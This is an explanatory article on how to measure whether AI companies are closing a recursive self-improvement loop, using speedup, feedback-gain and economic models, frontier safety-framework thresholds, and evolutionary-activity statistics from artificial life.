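# Measuring how close AI systems are to closing the self-improvement loop, with methods from artificial life

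## The AI development loop and the plateau problem in artificial life

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The self-improvement loop is the cycle in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help build the next. It is hard to measure how close this loop is to sustaining itself, because a company's models can improve for many reasons besides the help of earlier models. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry, have worked on a similar question since the 1990s. They let populations of computer programs evolve and watch whether anything new keeps appearing, but the populations usually stop producing anything new.

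### Four stages, and where the loop would close

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build one in four stages.

Data curation starts with web pages, books, computer code and text from earlier models. Curators remove duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind to keep, and pass on a training set. Architecture design starts with a computing budget and the results of trials on small models. Designers decide how many layers the network has and how information moves between them. They pass on a blueprint, which is in effect a network whose weights are still random.

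Training uses the dataset and the blueprint to produce the model's weights. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Developers then adjust the weights further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Evaluation tests the finished model for skill and safety and produces scores, which somebody uses to decide whether to release the model, repair it or drop it.

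In practice, these stages don't run strictly in order. To find out whether a new filter for web text is useful, a laboratory trains one small model with the filter and another without it, then compares the two. The earlier stages therefore also include small-scale training and evaluation.

If AI did all four stages, a model that passed evaluation would curate the dataset for its successor, then design, train and evaluate that successor. The loop would close between evaluation and the next round of curation, where somebody decides which changes worked and carries them forward. Extensive automation elsewhere does not make up for a gap there. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the process, allows for a highly autonomous workflow that closes little of the loop because its outputs fail evaluation or never reach the next system. Chips and electricity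 still come from outside, though *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes chip designs and manufacturing processes among the things AI might improve, which would extend the loop well beyond these four stages.

### Automation and recursive self-improvement

AI R&D automation means using AI to do research and development work that people would otherwise do. The degree of automation is the share of the coding, experiments and decisions that AI handles.

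Recursive self-improvement is about whether each gain makes the system better at producing the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could design more capable successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later defined recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026).

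Current usage blurs the two. *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation, with no human intervention needed. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term similarly, for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor.

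But full automation and recursive improvement can each occur without the other. Imagine a laboratory in which AI does everything. Each model builds its successor in a month with a fixed amount of computing, and each successor scores five points higher on some fixed exam. The tenth model achieves no more improvement in its month than the first did, so the process is automated but not recursive. In a second laboratory, people still choose every experiment, but each new model lets the team gain the next five points with a fifth less computing. This laboratory is only partly automated, but it has the recursive property for as long as the computing needed keeps falling.

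*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" in a way that fits this example. The gain is positive if the successor that a system helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources and information. For self-improvement to count as recursive, the gain has to stay positive over several generations, with every system contributing to its successor. Faster progress is not enough to show this, because, as the paper points out, progress can speed up even while each further improvement takes more work, if enough additional contributors join in and share their results.

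*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can carry out together as one research system. It does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. The paper also cautions that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process.

Researchers have seen recursive self-improvement in a small way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliable acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds, on a rough calculation, that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

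### What AI does now and what people still decide

Anthropic's essay describes the present division of labour in more detail, with figures up to May 2026. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Code is easier to count than experiments, but experiments matter more for the loop. Anthropic repeats one test of experimental work with every model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make that program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-times result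 as a speedup of real training, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting program had. The test is informative as a comparison between models and with a skilled person, but people had fixed the task's goal and measure of success beforehand.

In a second experiment, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom to work on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

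Judgment about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The rise is evidence of improvement, but the percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because the test uses only moments when the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

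According to Anthropic, people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Six months later, the AI Security Institute described nearly the same division of work, in which AI systems write and run code, fix research infrastructure, carry out experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reported for Axios that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments at people's direction.

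In all four stages of development, then, AI does most of the execution, while people decide what to attempt and whether to believe the outcome. This division is also shifting. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written after an expert workshop, notes that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing so much code, human review of it became the new bottleneck. This is an instance of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which states that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. Even so, the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

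### Tierra, Avida and open-ended evolution

Digital evolution is the branch of artificial life that works with computer programs that copy themselves. The copies occasionally contain errors, and some variants leave more descendants than others. These conditions are enough for natural selection, which runs at computer speed.

Artificial life became well known through Tierra, a system the ecologist Thomas Ray built in 1990. Its organisms are short programs in a simple machine language that live in a shared block of memory. The ancestor was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Each program receives slices of processor time, runs its instructions and writes its offspring into free memory. Random mutations change some of the instructions. When the memory fills up, Tierra deletes the oldest programs and those that have generated the most errors. Ray set no target, so a program succeeded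 by copying itself quickly and lasting long enough to do it again.

*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) recounts how programs in Tierra evolved faster ways of copying themselves, and how parasites then appeared, short programs that could reproduce only with the help of longer "hosts". Tierran programs find their own routines by searching memory for matching patterns, or templates, and the search can land on a neighbour's code. A program with the right template could therefore run another program's copying routine. Ray had not planned for this, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) includes it in a collection of such surprises. Hyperparasites evolved later. They took processor time from other programs in order to reproduce, and some could reproduce only in groups.

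Avida, inspired by Tierra, followed at Caltech in 1993. Each program occupies a cell on a grid and has its own simulated processor. The larger difference from Tierra is that the researcher can reward programs for performing chosen computations, such as arithmetic on numbers they find in their surroundings. A rewarded program gets extra processor time and so can reproduce faster. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* describes the original design, in which the average time slice stayed constant, so a bonus for one program left less time for the others. Selection in Avida thus depends on both the programs' own success at replicating and a set of rewards that *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes as externally imposed by the researcher.

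Both systems went the same way. They produced a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out, in the words of Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, whereas life on Earth has gone on generating new forms for about four billion years. Standish also ran an experiment that shows how misleading the surface of such a system can be. He wanted to know whether Tierran programs became more complex over time, and he defined complexity as the part of a program that does some work. Take a program of length ℓ, in a language of 32 instructions, and count the programs of that length that behave identically; if there are Ω of them, the complexity is

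C = ℓ − log₃₂ Ω.

A program of 80 instructions with 32²⁰ equivalents has a complexity of 60, because 20 instructions' worth of its code could be anything. Standish judged behaviour by running programs against one another in pairs, and he estimated Ω, the number of equivalents, by sampling mutations because counting them all was infeasible.

Over a run of six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor had a complexity score of about 70, while a 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through scored about 34, meaning it had half as much working content. Standish concedes that this single run was not especially long, so it cannot rule out that complexity would have taken off later. He also allocated processor time in proportion to program size, which removed the usual penalty for length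 and let padding accumulate.

Avida's programs did become more complex when the researchers specified a sequence of arithmetical operations and rewarded success with processor time. Standish suspected that, without such rewards, both systems exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity. A plateau here is a state in which a system still changes but no longer produces lasting improvement.

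The opposite of a plateau is open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new adaptations without settling down. The problem is to find the conditions under which an artificial system will evolve this way. By Standish's count, about six of the 14 open problems that the field listed around 2000 touched on this problem. Ray held that a system is alive if it can replicate itself and evolve open-endedly. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* observes that the creatures in Tierra, his own system, fail this standard.

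Researchers still disagree about the exact definition of open-endedness. Some require only continuing novelty, while others also require growing complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as producing new adaptive structures with no intrinsic upper bound on diversity or complexity. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out a problem with most definitions. They require the researcher to specify in advance what to count and along which dimensions, but a truly open-ended system would produce novelty along dimensions that nobody had anticipated.

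The comparison between an AI company and a population of self-copying programs has limits, but anyone measuring improvement in either has to rule out three things that can be mistaken for it: mere change, chance and outside help. Tierra's programs grew more than sixfold without becoming more complex. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chance is harder to spot than mere change. Some variants spread through a population by luck, and a laboratory that tries a thousand changes to a training recipe will find a few that score well by chance. Both kinds of system have also had outside help. Avida's programs grew more complex when researchers set them a series of rewarded tasks, and AI models have improved while people chose the problems, wrote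 the scoring rubrics and bought more chips.

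## Deciding what would count as a closed loop

The claim that an AI company has closed its self-improvement loop could mean at least three things. It could mean that AI does every step of the work, or that AI has sped up progress by a stated factor, such as two or five. It could also mean that the feedback gain is above one, so that each unit of improvement leads to more than one further unit and the process sustains itself. A company could meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other two.

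Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in several ways. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, notes that it can mean full automation, any feedback from a model's abilities to later improvements, or only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether AI could keep accelerating progress if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

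### The share of steps done without people

The share of work done by AI is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is a poor guide to speed. Suppose building a model takes 100 days, with stages that follow one another: 20 days for data curation, 15 for architecture design, 40 for training and 25 for evaluation. If AI makes the first three stages instant but people still evaluate at their old pace, AI has taken over 75% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. A new model still takes 25 days, so the company can build models at most four times as fast as before.

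In general, if each stage takes up a fraction p of the original time and then runs s times faster,

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + p₄/s₄).

If the first three stages become ten times faster instead of instant, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.075 + 0.25), or about 3.1. That is most of the gain available from those stages, so only faster evaluation would add much more. Automating a stage also doesn't necessarily make it faster. Training mostly involves waiting for chips, which takes just as long when an AI supervises it.

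OpenAI reports three days of work by AI agents for every day of work by its researchers, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, in Fortune. By volume, the agents' share is also 75%, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI works four times as fast. Agents work in parallel, and a company can raise the ratio by giving them jobs it would otherwise have skipped. The 75% in the invented example is a share of the time it takes to produce the next model, which is what matters for speed.

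A low share can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from automatability, the point at which AI could make improvements as good as human researchers' at equal cost. A company might pass that point and still keep its researchers because of regulation or because it adopts new tools slowly.

### Acceleration past a stated factor

To say that AI has doubled the rate of progress, a company needs a unit of progress, an earlier period to compare with and a reason to credit AI with the difference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives a worked example of the unit. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, "effective" scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

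This standard is demanding if AI improves only the algorithms. With computing power still tripling, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in the year, as much as it normally rises in three. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Under a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), AI would have to speed up researchers' labour by roughly four to nine times for progress to double.

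Even a well-measured doubling in the rate of progress doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. A laboratory that used to gain 10 points a year on some scale might gain 20 after adopting AI agents, and then 20 every year after that. It would pass a test for doubling even though its progress sped up only once.

### Feedback gain

If a first improvement is worth one unit and each improvement leads to another 0.8 times its size, the rounds add 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. The total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five units, so progress from this source levels off. With a gain of 1.1 instead of 0.8, the rounds add 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and the total grows without limit, reaching about 16 units after ten rounds and 164 after thirty.

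After three rounds, though, the totals are only 2.4 and 3.3. A noisy benchmark could easily hide that difference, so anyone who judges by early results may mistake a process that will stop for one that won't. A gain of 0.8 is still useful, since it multiplies the value of every discovery by five.

Real research complicates this sum because successive improvements usually get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) builds the difficulty in. Its measure of capability is how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at constant quality, on a logarithmic scale. Four quantities then describe the loop:

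- The potential gain, a, is the proportional rise in research productivity that one more unit of capability could bring.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, integration and training to reach the next system. The realised gain is g = χa.
- Frontier hardness, σ, is the proportional fall in research productivity per unit of capability as the easier discoveries run out.
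- The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement and its return as better research.

People can remain inside this loop. If they check and integrate AI's contributions efficiently, χ can be high with plenty of human involvement.

To find out whether the loop amplifies improvements, the model gives the system a small lead, ξ, over its expected path, as a lucky discovery might, and follows what happens to the lead:

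dξ/dt = v[g ξ(t − τ) − σ ξ(t)],

where v is the current pace of progress. The first term is the lead from some time ago, now making research more productive. The second is the extra difficulty of working further out. The path is unstable, in the sense that the lead grows instead of fading, when

R = g/σ = χa/σ > 1.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a is 0.3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. Then R is 0.75 and the lead fades. If the company improves its review process so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the lead grows, even though the AI is no more capable.

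The pace v multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on whether R exceeds one. A company that doubles its staff and chips moves faster but may be no closer to a self-sustaining loop. The delay does not affect the threshold either, but it limits how quickly a lead can grow. With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the lead can grow by at most 20% every half-year, or 44% a year, however much the company spends on research. Just above the threshold, growth is slow enough to look like ordinary acceleration. The slope of a benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence for or against a closed loop.

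The ratio R can also fall back below one. This eventually happens if a research approach has a limit, because hardness rises without bound as the system nears it. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another period of growth.

The paper illustrates this with simulations. Without feedback, the simulated system reaches a level labelled artificial general intelligence after 24 years and one labelled superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, with R below one throughout, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. In a stronger case, R rises slightly above one but falls back well before the system reaches the first level, at 13 years. Existing data don't separate a, χ and σ, so the paper uses values chosen to produce contrasting results, and the times are not forecasts. But the simulations show that a large speedup is not the same as a gain above one.

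In this model, measuring one company at a time can also be misleading. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 on their own, and each also gains 0.4 from an equal improvement at the other, through published papers or departing staff. Together they have a ratio of 1.1, but an auditor who examined either one alone would conclude that its improvements die out.

### Estimating the gain

Cunningham and colleagues (also September 2026) arrive at a similar threshold from economics and quantify it. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. They measure the links between quantities as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

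Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in A increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, with outside inputs held constant. If the flow rises by less, it shrinks relative to what developers have already achieved, and percentage growth slows. Past progress affects the flow by two routes. It makes further discoveries easier or harder directly, and it produces more capable AI, which then helps with research. The condition is

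ε(flow, A) + ε(flow, C) × ε(C, A) > 1,

where C is AI capability and ε(flow, A) is the elasticity of the flow with respect to A. If human labour, AI labour and experiments combine into a single quantity called research effort, the condition becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and research effort to both triple each year, so the return is about one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes the third term about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute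 would.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, the product exceeds one if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The available figures suggest less than that. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI multiplied their output by about four, compared with no clear benefit at the start of the period. A fourfold rise over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. That makes the product of the three terms about 0.56, well below one.

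Small changes to the inputs would change this result substantially. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only human tasks, which are part of research effort. Both points would lower the gain. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit per point was probably rising, so the gain per point may be higher for the latest models. The return to research is just as uncertain. One estimate they cite has efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that would reduce the requirement to about 7% a point, which is below 9%. However, research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. METR calls the calibration very loose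 and says it cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

### Compute and harder ideas

Many economists would expect the gain to stay below one because ideas get harder to find. In research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of new ideas with respect to existing ones is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady growth in those industries has required more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put this direct effect below one.

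This does not settle the matter, because AI progress can also feed back through a second route, AI doing AI research, which had no equivalent in semiconductors. But it does raise how much AI must contribute. As Cotra points out, a company that speeds up also uses up its easy discoveries sooner, while its human workforce grows at much the same rate as before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace.

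The second objection is that researchers need compute to test ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If there are a hundred times as many ideas to test on the same chips, testing becomes the slow stage in the bottleneck calculation. How serious this is depends on how far better planning can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

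Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues found algorithms for the main phase of training had improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest. In an extreme version of this, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further does nothing. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but a company would not benefit from them until it had more chips.

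However, more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this route, though they expect it to work more slowly. An auditor then has to decide where the loop ends, because a chip purchase is outside help if the loop covers only the research department, but part of the feedback if it covers the whole company. On these models, there might be no intelligence explosion even with every step automated, although I. J. Good thought a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one. Compute is the more serious of the two objections in the near term, because chip supply depends on factories and power stations that AI research does not speed up directly.

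### The thresholds companies have written down

The three leading American developers have each set thresholds for AI that does AI research, in documents that either commit them to safeguards or recommend safeguards. Anthropic's policy took effect in its present form on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied it to a new model.

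| Document | Share of the work | Acceleration | Feedback gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | "double the rate of progress", plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation | The trend must seem likely to bring "even greater acceleration" |
| OpenAI, Critical level | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | No test |
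| Google | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No test |

All three documents treat the share and the acceleration as alternatives, and they define the share by what AI could do, regardless of who actually does the work. Anthropic counts a model that could replace its researchers at up to five times their cost, while Google requires roughly comparable costs. A model that could do the whole job at four times the cost would therefore meet only Anthropic's definition.

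The acceleration tests differ more. Suppose AI cuts the time a company takes to produce a new generation of models from 20 weeks to eight. That is two and a half times as fast, enough to meet Anthropic's factor of two but not OpenAI's factor of five, which would require four weeks. Whether it meets Google's test depends on what "substantially" means, because Google gives no number. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months. Three months at five times the 2024 pace brings as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace, which is a lot to allow before a threshold that calls for halting further development.

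OpenAI defines its Critical level as "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", which treats self-improvement and full automation as the same thing, though they can occur separately. Its lower level, High, applies when a model's effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. High is closest to an acceleration test because it measures help to people, but it concerns the researchers' work, not the company's progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework has no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman" research scientist from models that already beat people at narrow tasks. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators.

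Anthropic's acceleration test is the most exact. Progress must be twice the expected rate and twice the fastest earlier rate that lasted at least three model generations without much help from AI. In July, the company reworded the threshold to exclude cases where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel AI's contribution. A company short of chips could therefore depend heavily on AI and stay below the threshold. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed it.

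Anthropic comes closest to a test of feedback gain when it requires that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration. However, its policy gives no method for judging this, and a doubled rate is not enough. Evidence is missing on how much more productive each new model makes the research that leads to its successor. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of this. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare what they achieve. On their central estimates, the teams with the newer model would have to be about 15% more productive for each point of its lead on the index.

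## Measuring whether an evolving system keeps innovating

If a company's feedback gain were above one, new improvements would keep arriving, and enough of them would stay in use for later work to build on. To test whether an evolving system behaves this way, artificial life researchers track which innovations last, compare them with what would have lasted by chance, and follow the difference over time. This doesn't measure the gain, because a system can innovate at a steady rate for as long as outsiders supply what it needs. But it can detect a system that keeps changing without adding anything useful, as Tierra did when its programs grew longer. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls it the best test available, though few researchers use it.

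### Counting what stays in use

In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) wanted to count only the new genes that a population goes on using, because change alone is not evolution. A turbulent fluid changes constantly, for example, and organisms accumulate DNA that does nothing.

Bedau and Packard tried this on simulated "bugs" that search a grid for food. Each bug has a table of 1,024 entries, which act as its genes, and each entry links something the bug might sense to a move. They attached a counter to every entry. The counter rose by one whenever the bug used the entry, passed to the bug's offspring along with the gene, and went back to zero if the gene mutated. Since moving used up food, they reasoned that a gene in use over many generations must be useful enough to make up for the food it used.

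Most systems leave no record of how often an organism used a gene, so Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, adopted a simpler rule that also works for fossils. They choose a component whose appearance and survival they will track, such as a gene, a genotype (an organism's full set of genes) or a family of related species. The component's evolutionary activity increases by one for every time step in which it exists.

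Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process and Transform their Environment*, sets out the formulas most clearly. Let Δᵢ(t) be 1 if component i exists at time t and 0 otherwise. Then:

- Activity of a component: aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(1) + Δᵢ(2) + … + Δᵢ(t) while it exists, and 0 once it has gone.
- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0.
- Total cumulative activity: A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t).
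- Mean cumulative activity: Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) ÷ D(t).

Suppose a researcher takes six snapshots of a small population. Component A is present in all six, B in the first three, C from the third onwards and D in the last two.

| Snapshot | A | B | C | D | Diversity | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
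| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | – | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | – | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

The total drops at snapshot 4 because B disappears and its three units no longer count. By snapshot 6 the activities are 6, 4 and 2, so the total is 12, the diversity is 3 and the mean is 4.

*Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of moving patterns in a simulated world that conserves mass, uses two alternatives to adding one unit of activity per time step. Under the first, a component gains activity in proportion to its mass, so common components count for more. Under the second, it gains activity only when its share of the population rises, so long periods without change add nothing.

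### The neutral shadow

A component can also last a long time by luck, especially where deaths are few. To find out how much luck explains, Bedau and colleagues run a second population next to the real one, with random selection. They call it the neutral shadow, and it works as follows:

1. When an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow reproduces.
2. The child inherits its parent's genotype unless a mutation, at the same rate as in the real run, gives it a new one.
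3. When an organism dies in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow dies.

Members of the shadow don't eat, move or meet one another, so no genotype can survive by being useful. Any activity that builds up there comes from chance and the timing of births and deaths.

The shadow also helps the researcher decide which components count as new and adaptive. The researcher sets a band of activity from a₀ to a₁. Components below a₀ haven't lasted long enough to rule out luck, and those above a₁ are too old to be new. New activity is the sum of the activities inside the band, divided by the diversity:

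A_new(t) = (1 ÷ D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), for components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁.

If nothing in the example's shadow ever exceeds 2, a band of 3 to 5 is reasonable. At snapshot 5, A and C are both in the band, and new activity is 8/3. At snapshot 6, A has 6 and D has 2, so only C is in the band, and new activity falls to 4/3. It falls because A has passed the top of the band, not because the population has become less inventive, so researchers look at long-run trends.

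In real data the two populations overlap, because a few shadow genotypes survive for a very long time. Bedau and colleagues plot how common each level of activity is in the real run and in the shadow, and find the level where the two curves cross. An activity count at that level is equally likely to have come from either population. In one of their runs the curves crossed at 210,000 time steps, and they set the band from 170,000 to 250,000. In the lower half of this band, luck is still the more likely explanation, which is a good reason to subtract the shadow's own new activity as well.

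They subtract the shadow's cumulative activity in the same way. Suppose the shadow in the example has a total activity of 4 at snapshot 6. The excess is then 12 − 4 = 8, so chance could account for a third of the raw total. If the shadow's total had been 12, there would be no evidence of adaptation, even though A had survived throughout. New activity stays at 4/3 because nothing in the shadow reaches the band.

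The excess mean also depends on the shadow's diversity. If the shadow's total of 4 comes from two components with an activity of 2 each, its mean is 2 and the excess mean is 4 − 2 = 2. Rechtsteiner and Bedau, in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, divide this difference by the shadow's mean. Here that gives 2 ÷ 2 = 1, which means the real components have on average 100% more activity than chance would give them.

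Rechtsteiner and Bedau tested the method on a simple world where bugs had to learn to stay on a strip of food one cell wide. In a typical run of five million time steps, the real population had about a quarter as many genotypes as its shadow, but its genotypes had lasted much longer. Selection should have this effect, since it removes poor genotypes early and preserves good ones.

The same paper warns against treating excess activity as a measure of quality. Higher excess activity means that usefulness explains more of the components' survival, but the components may not have improved at what they do.

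Building a shadow can be difficult because the researcher has to find every point at which selection acts. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, describes this as a challenge in many systems and uses a persistence filter instead. Rechtsteiner and Bedau used a generic neutral model, which needs only the population size, the reproduction rate, the number of genes and their variants, and the mutation rate. In the food-strip world, its results were almost identical to the purpose-built shadow's, though one simple world is a limited test.

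### No activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity

Once the run is long enough to show a trend, and the researcher has subtracted the shadow's activity, the three statistics place the system in a class. Bedau and colleagues proposed these:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| Bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
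| Unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In the last class, total activity grows because the number of components grows. Channon adds two more ways to qualify, both with unbounded mean activity, one with bounded diversity and the other with unbounded diversity. In every version, the unbounded class requires both positive new activity and unbounded total activity.

*Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution* (Bedau, 1999) explains why neither total activity nor new activity is enough alone. Total activity measures the extent of adaptation, or how much useful material has accumulated, while new activity measures its intensity, or how quickly new adaptations arrive.

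If ten useful components survive forever and nothing new joins them, their total activity goes from 10 to 20 to 30 and keeps growing, but new activity is zero once all ten have passed out of the band. The system has stopped innovating, and its total rises only because the old components are getting older. Dolson and colleagues list this as a separate class, "uncreative", which later researchers added to the original scheme.

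In another example, ten components each last five time steps, and two are replaced by new ones at every step. At any moment there are two components at each activity from 1 to 5, so total activity is always 30. With the same band of 3 to 5, new activity is always (6 + 8 + 10) ÷ 10, or 2.4. This system innovates constantly but accumulates nothing, because it loses old adaptations as fast as it gains new ones.

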